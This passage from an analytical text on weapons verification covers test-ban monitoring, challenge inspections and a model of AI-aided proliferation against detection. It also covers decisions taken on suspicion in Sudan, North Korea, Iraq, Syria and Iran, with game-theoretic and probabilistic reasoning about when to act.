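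The voting rules matter as much as the delays. A chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless 31 members of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a suspected state needs many active supporters. A test-ban inspection goes ahead only if 30 of the 51 members of that treaty's own council vote for it within four days, so abstentions help the suspected state.

### The test-ban monitoring network

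The test-ban treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's sensor network is already operating, with more than 300 of its 337 planned facilities ready, and is the largest example of pre-positioned monitoring.

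The plan includes 170 seismic stations. Only 11 stations are needed to detect explosions in the oceans, because sound carries far under water. Sixty measure infrasound, sound waves in the air too low-pitched for people to hear. Eighty draw air through filters, and half of those are also meant to detect radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground test even when everything else stays buried. The remaining 16 facilities are laboratories that analyse samples.

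The first three kinds of sensor can show when and where something exploded, but only radioactive material shows that the explosion was nuclear. That material may reach a station late or not at all. A station in Japan detected xenon 55 days after North Korea's February 2013 test, and the network found none after the 2009 test.

Every station sends its data to a centre in Vienna, which passes it on to all the treaty's signatories. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that the treaty organisation now uses machine learning to help distinguish earthquakes from explosions. The centre publishes lists of events but leaves governments to decide whether any of them was a nuclear test. A small country can therefore check an American accusation against the same recordings that Washington receives. In 1979, most of the argument over the double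 flash concerned data from a single American satellite.

If sensors record a suspicious event, the treaty would allow up to 40 inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, five times what Moscow had offered in 1960. They could stay for 60 days, extendable to 130, and could drill if the council agreed. They would need to start quickly because the most useful form of xenon loses half its radioactivity in a little over five days, so less than half would remain after the six days allowed for the team's arrival. Radioactive argon, which forms when an explosion irradiates calcium in rock, lasts several weeks longer.

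The treaty organisation has practised this search but has no legal right to carry out a real one. It held its first large exercise in Kazakhstan in 2008 and another near the Dead Sea in Jordan in November and December 2014. In Jordan, the inspectors had about 150 tonnes of equipment and five weeks to investigate a fictional test, while other participants played officials of the suspected state and negotiated over access. The inspectors used most of the techniques the treaty permits, including flights, recordings of aftershocks and gas sampling. Jordan was a willing host, so the exercise tested the inspectors' methods much better than it tested what would happen if a government refused.

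### Why states leave the strongest rights unused

A government that demands an inspection risks finding nothing. Suppose it puts the probability of a secret programme at 75%, as after the two warning signs in the earlier example, and the inspection would find proof of a real programme half the time. The chance of finding nothing is 62.5%. If it finds nothing, the government should still put the probability at 60%, but many other governments will regard the suspect as cleared.

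In 1993, the United States alleged that the Chinese ship *Yinhe* was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology, and the episode became a standard Chinese example of unreliable American intelligence.

Governments have other reasons to hesitate. They may have to reveal how they learned of the site. The suspect may demand an inspection in return, as Russia did with Western drug companies. It may also fear spying, a concern that gained support in 1999 when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq. And if the suspect refuses entry, the accuser needs a way to respond, which was also Ikle's point about detection.

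Defenders of the Chemical Weapons Convention argue that the right to demand an inspection can deter violations even if no one uses it. Dresher's game only partly supports this argument, because its inspector does inspect when the odds favour it. If no government has used the right since 1997, a violator may reasonably conclude that none will.

The record offers some evidence for that view. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in April 2017. In 2018 Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury and invited international experts to confirm what the poison was, but did not demand to inspect a Russian laboratory. The threat of a challenge inspection evidently did not deter Syria or, if Britain was right, Russia. Both could also count on a Russian veto in the Security Council, so the right may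 work better against governments without such protection, though nobody can count the programmes it discouraged.

The IAEA's experience suggests that access becomes easier to request when it is used often. Additional Protocol visits that find nothing are routine, whereas the first challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention would cause an international crisis whatever it found. Members of the convention could make challenge inspections less alarming by inviting them at their own sites, though a suspected state might still treat the first unfriendly request as an attack.

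### Can detection keep pace with AI?

Inspectors gained most of these powers after a failure showed that the old ones were inadequate. Allison and Herzog model what happens if detection keeps improving in such steps while AI's help to weapons designers grows more smoothly and quickly. They intend the model to compare policies, not to predict the future.

The model gives each side a score. The score for technologies that help a secret nuclear programme, $P$, starts at 20 and grows towards a ceiling of 120. The score for detection, $D$, starts at 50, because the paper assumes that detectors are ahead today, and rises by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

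$$0.10 + \frac{0.90}{1+e^{0.4(P-D)}}.$$

Detection is almost certain at the start, 55% likely when the scores are equal, and about 12% likely when the proliferator is ten points ahead. The probability never falls below 10%. States make an average of one secret attempt every 20 years. In some versions, attempts become up to four times as frequent once $P$ is far ahead of $D$.

Allison and Herzog also test a programme of large, early investments in detection. It adds 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and makes the detection curve steeper. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

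| Early growth of $P$ | Usual upgrades | Large early upgrades | Usual upgrades, more attempts | Large early upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the fastest case, the proliferator overtakes the detectors after about 1.1 years, and the large upgrades delay this by only about four months. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would do better to restrict the spread of the technology, for example through export controls or limits on access to AI models, and to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

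In the slowest case, the risk nearly disappears only because the calculation ends at ten years. Under the model's equations, the proliferator overtakes even the improved detectors after about 10.3 years unless they are upgraded further. With the usual upgrades, the proliferator takes the lead after 6.3 years, so the investment delays this by about four years.

The paper also seems wrong to report that raising its assumed minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest case. The greatest possible chance of evading detection would fall only from 90% to 85%, so the reduction should be about 6%. The paper's finding that the frequency of attempts matters a great deal is more plausible, because the expected number of undetected attempts rises in proportion to that frequency.

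The model's main weakness is its scores. No measurement shows that detection is at 50 today, or that a ten-point lead should leave inspectors unable to detect almost anything. The single score for $P$ also combines designing a weapon with producing the uranium or plutonium for it. AI may help much more with design, which a small team can do in an ordinary building, than with production. With such help, Iraq's programme might have needed fewer than 7,000 scientists, but its magnets would still have needed the electricity supply that made inspectors suspicious of Tarmiya.

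## 1998 to 2008: Decisions taken on suspicion in Sudan, North Korea, Iraq and Syria

The inspection rights of the 1990s played little part in four decisions that governments took on suspicion over the following decade. The United States bombed a factory in Sudan and Israel bombed a reactor in Syria, both without asking for an inspection. The United States also bargained with North Korea for a visit, and it led an invasion of Iraq while UN inspectors were asking for more time.

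| Case | Evidence at the time | Options considered | Step taken | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Shifa, Sudan, 1998 | One soil sample and reports of al-Qaeda's interest in chemical weapons | Strike, or wait for better intelligence | Cruise missile strike | The plant made medicines, and nobody confirmed the chemical |
| Kumchang-ri, North Korea, 1998–99 | Satellite pictures of a large excavation | Abandon a nuclear agreement, or negotiate access | Visit, alongside food aid | Empty tunnels |
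| Iraq, 2002–03 | Gaps in old accounts, informants and disputed purchases | Containment, longer inspections or invasion | Invasion | No weapons stockpiles and no active nuclear programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | Photographs taken inside the building | Diplomacy backed by threats, or a strike | Israeli air strike | The IAEA judged that it was very likely a reactor |

### The soil sample from Khartoum

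On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later, American cruise missiles hit al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. US officials said the plant had been producing EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX.

Their physical evidence was a soil sample. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reported that it was supposedly collected two months before the attack and that a laboratory analysed it a month later. Officials released few other details. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Sudanese factory destroyed by US now a shrine*, the sample came from outside the plant's main gate.

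The CIA had reasons to worry about Sudan. Jamal al-Fadl, a former employee of Osama bin Laden, walked into an American embassy in 1996 and became a major source on al-Qaeda, according to the 9/11 Commission. In court testimony that The New York Review of Books printed, he described a trip in 1993 or early 1994 connected with chemical weapons. But this information was old and did not single out al-Shifa.

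Some officials knew the evidence was weak. Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the White House, at first advised that the government needed much better intelligence before considering action against the plant. State Department officials believed they had independent confirmation, but they were probably relying on the same report as the White House. The day before the strike, CIA director George Tenet told President Clinton's advisers that the agency was still trying to fill gaps in its intelligence on the target.

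The urgency came from Afghanistan, where the CIA expected al-Qaeda's leaders to gather on 20 August. The plant in Sudan would still be there later. About a month had passed since the laboratory result, probably long enough to try for another sample. Officials could reply that striking only the Afghan camps would have warned the plant's managers to remove any evidence. They also feared that nerve gas might reach an American city while they waited.

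The evidence became weaker after the strike. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* reported that chemists disputed the government's claim that EMPTA could only be used to make VX. Officials also gave several different reasons for choosing the plant. Thomas Tullius, a chemist working for the owner's lawyers, tested samples from the ruins and found no trace of EMPTA, though samples taken months later cannot prove what was in the soil in June 1998. In 1999 the United States released the owner's frozen bank accounts rather than defend its claims in court. A letter in The New York Review of Books (2002) still defended the decision as correct.

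An inspection soon after the strike might have settled more. Human Rights Watch (1998) urged Clinton to support a UN inspection of the ruins and to disclose the evidence. Sudan also asked for an inspection, but the United States opposed it. In April 2000 Clinton was still asking whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) sent him a summary of the evidence in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*. McCarthy was the official who had urged caution before the strike.

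The missiles killed a night watchman and destroyed one of Sudan's main sources of medicine. Nobody has reliably counted how many people suffered or died for lack of the drugs. In terms of the action threshold, officials relied on one unconfirmed test to judge a strike whose likely harm they had barely estimated.

### Paying to see a tunnel

In the same month, newspapers reported that American intelligence had found a huge excavation at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from North Korea's main nuclear centre. Analysts thought it might be meant for a reactor or a plant to extract plutonium. Either would have broken the 1994 plutonium freeze, and members of Congress threatened to stop paying for North Korea's fuel oil.

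Washington asked to see the site, and North Korea demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999 the two governments agreed on repeated visits. American officials denied paying for access, but around the same time they pledged about 600,000 tons of food aid and help with growing potatoes.

An American team entered in May 1999 and found an unfinished network of empty tunnels. Their shape was unsuitable for the type of reactor North Korea knew how to build and poorly suited to extracting plutonium. A second visit a year later found nothing new. North Korea had had nine months to remove equipment, but the delay mattered less than it would have at a laboratory, because the dimensions of a reactor hall cut into rock are hard to disguise.

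This was probably a false alarm, and it did fairly little harm. The food went to a country recovering from famine, and the plutonium freeze survived. Critics objected that North Korea had learned it could sell access to an empty site. The objection is sound, because a government that pays for every inspection gives its rival a reason to create more suspicious sites.

The visit also cleared only one site. Around this time, North Korea was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, with help from the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. American officials confronted it over this work in October 2002. North Korea then expelled the IAEA's inspectors, restarted its reactor and, in 2006, tested a bomb.

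### What London and Washington believed about Iraq

After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, foreign governments had little new information about its weapons. Sir John Chilcot's 2016 report on Britain's part in the Iraq war includes many of the assessments that ministers saw. In May 2001 the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepares Britain's agreed intelligence assessments, called its knowledge of developments since the inspectors left "patchy", according to the report's chapter *Development of UK strategy and options, September 2000 to September 2001*. The committee still saw grounds for concern, especially about missiles. It thought air strikes could destroy some facilities but were unlikely to set the programmes back much.

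A British options paper of March 2002 was similarly cautious. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, it advised that containment had frozen Iraq's nuclear programme and restricted its work on missiles. The options paper described the intelligence as poor and judged that the threat of Iraq using its weapons was no greater than in recent years. To win UN support for military action, Britain would need either proof of large-scale illegal work, which it did not have, or an Iraqi refusal to admit inspectors. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, complained that a draft paper on the threat did not quite show why Iraq was exceptional.

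After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the evidence about Iraq's weapons changed less than the American government's willingness to run risks. President George W. Bush feared that Iraq might give a weapon to terrorists. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear judgement, and Energy Department experts doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The British government claimed in a public dossier of September 2002 that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

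Military preparation had started well before then. *Development of UK strategy and options, April to July 2002* describes how a group of British officials and officers began contingency planning in April 2002. Simon Webb, a senior defence official, expected visible preparations to put useful pressure on Saddam Hussein at some point. They did so in September, when Saddam agreed to let inspectors return as American forces gathered. But the troops whose presence secured the inspectors' access could not stay in the Gulf indefinitely.

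### Inspections with a deadline

Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November 2002, gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Inspections resumed on 27 November. Hans Blix led a new UN commission, UNMOVIC. It looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA looked for nuclear work. Before leaving in March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before.

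The inspectors found empty chemical warheads from an earlier period and a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that could fly beyond the permitted 150 kilometres. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it had scrapped about 70 by the time the inspectors left. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His experts had concluded that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries and that the aluminium tubes were probably for rockets.

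Western intelligence services also suggested sites for inspectors to visit. Blix later said that inspectors found something of interest at only about three of the few dozen sites, and no weapons of mass destruction at any. How much this should have changed anyone's mind depends on how likely a visit was to find such weapons if Iraq had them.

Suppose an official was 90% sure that Iraq had them, and that inspectors then drew a blank at 30 suggested sites. If each visit had a 10% chance of finding weapons in an armed Iraq, the chance of 30 failures was about 4%, and the official's estimate should have fallen from 90% to 28%. If Iraq hid things so well that each visit had only a 2% chance, the estimate should have fallen to only 83%. (This treats the visits as independent. In practice, one bad informant may have suggested several of the sites.)

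In the autumn of 2002, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, Britain's JIC saw a serious risk that the inspectors would find no conclusive evidence "before military options start to close off in spring 2003". It believed that Iraq had split up its archives, hidden papers in officials' homes and built mobile production equipment. An analyst who accepted all this would learn little from a search that found nothing. The JIC did suggest what might improve the inspectors' chances, including interviewing scientists away from Iraqi officials, but it did not say how many failed searches should make it doubt that the weapons existed.

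The deadline was military. By March, the United States had more than 200,000 troops in the region and Britain about 46,000. Commanders did not want to fight in protective suits in the summer heat, and bringing the troops home would have removed the pressure on Iraq. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that the main remaining disarmament tasks would take months. Ten days later Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, and the invasion began on 20 March.

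Supporters of the war reasonably argued that Saddam cooperated only under threat of force, and that the threat could not last. But decision-makers should pay for tests like the inspections when the evidence is in the middle range. Planners could have prepared for a longer wait by rotating troops or keeping a smaller force in the Gulf. Waiting until autumn would have been expensive, but it would have cost far less than an unnecessary war.

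### What the searchers and the inquiries found

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched Iraq after the invasion. In 2004 it reported that the country had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no sign of a biological weapons programme after the mid-1990s. Saddam had hoped to rebuild some of these weapons once UN sanctions ended, and his engineers had been working on missiles that broke the range limit. Blix's inspectors had already found the missile violation, which suggests that they were better at detecting real violations than the JIC had assumed.

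*Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Butler, Chilcot and colleagues, 2004) compared British assessments with the reports behind them and with what searchers had found by then. Checks after the war had cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources, some of whom had passed on hearsay. The review found that analysts, who had underestimated Iraq before 1991, leaned towards worst-case estimates, which then lost their caveats and became accepted opinion. It expressed surprise that nobody had formally re-examined the intelligence as the inspectors kept finding nothing.

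An American commission led by Judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The commission's starkest example was an Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ factories. His information reached Washington in almost 100 reports, but American analysts had no direct access to him and did not establish whether he was reliable. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story. The commission also found that analysts had treated contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception and in effect required proof that the weapons did not exist. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions.

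Chilcot, who had also served on the Butler review, reported that neither the JIC nor ministers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons or programmes. He also found that ministers had presented the threat with more certainty than the intelligence justified, that Saddam posed no imminent threat in March 2003, and that containment could have continued for some time.

According to Chilcot, at least 150,000 Iraqis, most of them civilians, had died by July 2009, and more than a million people had lost their homes. 179 British and nearly 4,500 American service personnel died. The war cost Britain at least £9 billion and the United States about $800 billion in direct spending.

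According to the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Combating WMD* (2005), American forces in Iraq also could not have handled a weapons programme on the scale they expected, because the Defense Department had underestimated how complicated it would be to dismantle one. Some allies lacked basic protective suits and masks. If the intelligence had been right, looters might have reached stores of germs and chemicals before the specialists did. *Combating WMD* also warned that other countries would now doubt American claims, and suspected China of exploiting that doubt over North Korea's enrichment work. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant, so the agencies discredited over Iraq had been right to suspect a programme there.

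Levi (2004), in *Uncertainty and WMD*, argued that even flawless intelligence would not have made the decision on war obvious. A fair assessment in March 2003 might have been that Iraq probably had few weapons or none, could not account for some old stocks and would like to rearm one day. Officials could still have disagreed about what to do.

One bad outcome does not prove that an estimate was unreasonable. Wolf, in *Looking Backward and Forward*, points out that if the odds were five to one that Iraq had such weapons, finding none would be no great surprise. He would blame the estimators only if several unrelated estimates failed. This is a defence of the estimate, but not of how analysts reached it. The inquiries objected to unchecked sources and untested assumptions, which would have been faults even if searchers had found a stockpile.

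### Stages of a threat and the one per cent argument

The Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 said the United States would act against emerging threats before they were fully formed. Officials called this pre-emption, which traditionally means striking an enemy who is about to attack. The war in Iraq was preventive, because it was meant to stop a danger that might develop later.

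In the National Defense University's *Preemptive Action* (2004), the university's analyst Elaine Bunn charted the possible responses to an adversary at five stages on the path to an attack. In the first, the adversary has not yet committed itself to seeking a weapon. It then gathers scientists, knowledge and materials, acquires a usable weapon, prepares to use it and finally uses it. Diplomacy and security guarantees suit the beginning. While the adversary is gathering what it needs, the options also include economic pressure, boarding ships, covert action and military strikes. Once use is imminent, strikes and defences remain, and after an attack the authorities at home also have to help the victims.

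The chart is useful for planning because it shows officials that they have less drastic options early on. However, it sorts responses by how far the adversary has got and leaves out how sure the government is of that. In 2003 the US government believed that Iraq had reached the stage of usable weapons, when it was close to the beginning. A planner would need to check each response against the strength of the evidence as well as the supposed stage.

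Some plans paid more attention to speed. According to a Cato Institute commentary that draws on press reports, the United States approved a contingency plan in 2004 for strikes against "imminent" threats from countries such as Iran or North Korea. The defence secretary had also ordered forces to stay ready to attack hostile states that were developing such weapons. Responding faster leaves less time to check whether a report is mistaken.

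The journalist Ron Suskind attributed a much simpler rule to Vice President Dick Cheney. In November 2001, after hearing that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, Cheney reportedly said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In a summary for general readers of *Known Unknowns* (2014), their paper on the theory of preventive war, Debs and Monteiro call the invasion of Iraq the paradigmatic application of this "one percent doctrine".

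By the action threshold, acting on a 1% chance is worthwhile only if acting on a real threat averts a net loss at least 99 times the harm of acting on a false alarm. The rule assumes this is so, which is easy to believe of an investigation into a few scientists but not of the war in Iraq. Based on the Iraqi deaths that Chilcot reported, the war would have needed to save a net 15 million people if the threat was real. Based on its cost to the American treasury, it would have needed to avert damage of about $80 trillion, roughly twice the world's yearly output at the time.

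Officials did not expect the war to kill that many people. Suppose they feared a nuclear attack that would kill a million people and expected a war to kill 10,000, whether or not the threat was real. If the war were certain to prevent the attack, it would save more lives than it took only if the probability that the threat was real exceeded 10,000 divided by a million, or 1%. If the war kills 150,000, that threshold rises to 15%. The one per cent rule was therefore about right for the short war that many officials expected, but it set the threshold far too low for the war that took place.

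The probability in this calculation, the chance of a nuclear attack if there is no war, is also easy to misjudge, because an attack requires several things to go wrong. An official might have been 90% sure that Iraq had a weapons programme, given it an even chance of producing a bomb, and seen a 5% chance that the bomb would then be used on a city. These multiply to about 2%, which is above the threshold for a cheap war but far below the threshold for the war that was actually fought. These illustrative figures show how an official could be nearly certain of a programme and still have a weak case for invading.

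### Why a disarmed state may keep others guessing

According to an account based on captured Iraqi records, Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq's secret weapons were gone but rejected a suggestion that Iraq remove all doubt, because he thought this would embolden his enemies to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites this account and uses game theory to show when such behaviour makes sense.

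In the model, a big power faces a small one that starts without advanced weapons. The small power secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. The big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who never attacks; a hawk, who always attacks; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is unlikely to be armed. The small power does not know which type of leader it faces.

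Compulsory inspections force an unarmed small power to reveal its weakness, and opportunists attack it, so it has a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, an opportunist cannot be sure that an attack is safe. This doubt protects the small power even if it has no weapons, so it has less reason to acquire them.

Suppose half of possible leaders are doves, 40% are opportunists and 10% are hawks. The small power loses 100 if it is attacked without weapons, or 20 if it has them. A weapons programme lowers its payoff by 16 and works half the time.

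- **Inspections.** Working weapons deter the opportunists, which saves 40% of 100, and reduce the damage from hawks by 10% of 80. That makes them worth 48. With an even chance of success, the programme is worth 24, which is more than it costs, so the small power always tries to arm. It ends up armed half the time.
- **Ambiguity.** The chance of attack is now the same whether or not the small power is armed, so weapons help only if an attack comes. If that chance is 40%, they are worth 32 and the programme is worth 16, exactly what it costs. The small power can then settle on trying to arm half the time, and it ends up armed only a quarter of the time.

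The 40% figure fits if risk tolerance is evenly distributed among opportunists. When there is a one-in-four chance that the small power is armed, three-quarters of opportunists still attack, and so do the hawks. In this example, ambiguity halves the spread of weapons, but it also leads to more attacks overall, including some that opportunists would regret.

A small power that has weapons may also hide them, because the big power might take their disclosure as a sign that its leader is dangerous and attack. The model includes a slight chance that the leader would share weapons with terrorists. The paper finds that a tough message that triggers inspections always increases the risk of proliferation. In that case, the small power tries to arm and admits inspectors only if it succeeds, so a refusal shows that it is unarmed. Washington usually took Iraqi obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons.

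The model explains Saddam's reluctance better than his later conduct. In the model, an unarmed small power never admits inspectors after a tough message, but Saddam was unarmed in 2002 and admitted them. Real inspectors also make mistakes, so he could not have proved he was unarmed in a single visit. He was watching Iran and his opponents at home as well as the United States. A bluff aimed at Iran may have been sensible until 2001 but disastrous afterwards.

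### Why a state may attack without proof

Debs and Monteiro look at the same problem from the attacker's side. In their model, a state decides whether to invest in weapons that will make it much stronger after a delay. Its rival, which may not detect the investment, must decide whether to attack before the weapons are ready.

If a state's rival could see every investment it made in weapons, the rival could threaten war before the weapons were finished, and the state would not waste its money on them. Peace would hold however large the potential shift in power. When investments can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Its rival knows this and may attack even though it has found no evidence of a weapons programme.

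For example, suppose that 40 of 100 similar states would start a secret nuclear programme, and that a rival would detect half of these programmes. Of the 80 states where it detects nothing, 20, or 25%, would have a programme. If a preventive war would do the rival a fifth as much harm as letting one of these states get the bomb, it gains on average by attacking when the chance of a programme is above 20%. It would therefore attack a state even without evidence of a programme. If it could detect 80% of programmes, only 8 of the remaining 68 states, or 12%, would have one, and it would not attack. This example leaves out that better detection also makes states less willing to start a programme.

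War is therefore more likely when information is poor and when the expected shift in power is large compared with the expected losses from fighting. Debs and Monteiro use this to explain why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea, which actually had a nuclear programme. North Korean artillery could have devastated South Korea in a war. Debs and Monteiro also think a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because the United States already had few options there. Iraq looked easy to defeat, and a bomb would have made its government almost impossible to remove.

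Other scholars doubt that the war was rational in this sense. David Lake argues that Washington ignored evidence against its beliefs and failed to study what the war would cost, while Saddam misjudged American resolve. In a reply to the theory, Spaniel objects that Saddam took credible steps to reopen negotiations just before the fighting started, and that imperfect information therefore cannot explain the war. Debs and Monteiro concede that their approach cannot explain why Bush's officials thought an Iraqi bomb would matter so much.

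The timing of the war also does not fit the theory well. In the theory, poor information causes preventive war, but from November 2002 the information was improving every week. A government acting as the theory describes should have become less eager to attack as the inspectors worked, unless it believed they could not detect a real programme. The theory probably explains the suspicion of Iraq better than the decision to cut the inspections short.

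### The Syrian reactor

American analysts had a better-founded suspicion in 2007. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes how it grew. From 2001, US intelligence agencies collected signs of contact between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrian officials, and later traced this contact back to about 1997. By 2003 they judged that the cooperation was probably nuclear but did not know where the work was taking place. Reports in 2005 pointed to a region in eastern Syria, where analysts searching satellite pictures found a large, plain building near the Euphrates at al Kibar.

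Satellite pictures of the building showed none of the cooling, ventilation or heavy electrical supply that would mark it as a reactor. In spring 2007 the analysts obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside. They confirmed that these showed the same building by matching the windows, doors and ducts with those in the satellite pictures. The interior photographs showed a steel-lined concrete vessel and a pattern of vertical tubes like those in North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon.

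The officials reported high confidence that the building was a reactor and, before the strike, medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build it. They believed that the reactor was for a weapons programme, but had low confidence in this.

To make a bomb using a reactor, a state also needs a supply of uranium fuel, a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, and a weapon design. The analysts had strong evidence only of the reactor. They had found no reprocessing plant in the area and no work on warheads. They inferred the reactor's purpose by ruling out alternatives. The site had no power lines, so it was not meant to supply electricity, and the reactor was less suited to research than those Syria already had. They also considered whether Syria was hosting the reactor for North Korea and decided it was not.

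The officials said "low confidence" because their belief that there was a weapons programme rested more on inference than on direct evidence, not because they thought a programme was unlikely. One of them said that the agencies had learned from earlier experience to separate evidence from assessment. This was an improvement on the Iraq estimates, in which analysts had presented inferences as findings.

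The distinction influenced the American decision. Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that he told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless American intelligence agencies called the site a weapons programme. American officials considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force to make Syria dismantle or permanently disable the reactor. Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence, so its leaders considered the reactor reason enough to attack.

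The two governments agreed on the facts but set different thresholds for acting. Israel had more to lose if the reactor produced a bomb. It could also expect relatively little harm from a strike, since the building stood alone in the desert. By contrast, in 2003 the British and American governments had planned to occupy the whole of Iraq, and had no confirmed target to bomb instead.

Israel also faced a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. Syria finished the cooling pipes in early August 2007, and analysts thought it could then start the reactor at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The officials said that the United States had shared intelligence but had not been asked for approval and had not given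 it.

Both governments then kept quiet because they feared that public exposure would push Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to retaliate. He did not retaliate. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) disclosed the reactor in April. By then, Syria had blown up the ruins, buried them and put another building on top. According to VOA, ElBaradei pointed out that Syria had been obliged to report any planned nuclear facility to the IAEA, and he promised to investigate. His inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. The agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

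If the United States had taken its photographs to the IAEA in the summer of 2007, inspectors could have demanded to see the building while it still stood, and a refusal would have strengthened the suspicion. But Syria might have used the delay to load the fuel, and North Korea's refusal in 1993 had shown how little the agency could do when a country refused an inspection. The strike removed the reactor with few harmful consequences, but it also destroyed the best evidence of what else Syria had been planning. In 2025, after Assad had fallen and a new government had given inspectors more access, the IAEA reported finding processed natural uranium at one of three other sites thought to be linked to the reactor.

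## 2002 to 2026: Iran with and without inspectors

In Syria, analysts had to work out whether a building was a reactor. Foreign governments knew from 2003 where Iran's main uranium plant was, and IAEA inspectors visited it regularly, but neither could establish what it was for. The machines that enrich uranium for a power station can enrich it further for a bomb, so Iran could keep to most of the rules for years and still get much of the way to a weapon.

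### From intent to warning time

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw an enrichment plant under construction. Iran had broken its safeguards agreement in other ways, but hiding an unfinished plant was not necessarily a breach. The rule at the time, Code 3.1, normally required a state to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. A modified version requires a report as soon as the state decides to build. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003 and renounced it in 2007, although the IAEA said Iran had no right to.

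In a November 2007 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. Two years earlier, they had been highly confident that Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. Most newspapers led with the halt, but the agencies also judged that Iran was at least keeping the option open, and that it could probably produce enough uranium for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015.

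President Bush wrote in his memoir that the estimate ruled out a military strike, because he could not explain bombing a country whose weapons programme his own agencies considered inactive. He had applied the same test to Syria that summer. Critics objected that the agencies had defined a weapons programme as design work and secret enrichment, which left out Natanz, where Iran was openly learning the hardest part of building a bomb. That criticism is fair, but the finding has held up well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some work had continued afterwards, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009.

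If Iran had stopped designing a bomb but kept improving its ability to make one, proof of intent was a poor basis for deciding when to act, because leaders can change their intentions quickly and satellites cannot detect the change. Governments could measure how much time they would have if Iran decided to build a bomb, so they began to plan around that instead.

On 25 September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building a second secret enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. That was too few to fuel a power station but enough, by Western estimates, to make material for about one bomb a year. If Fordow had stayed secret, warning times calculated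 from Natanz alone would have been wrong.

### What breakout time measures

Breakout time is the time a state would need, once it decided to, to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. For uranium, a simplified version is

$$T = \frac{W}{R},$$

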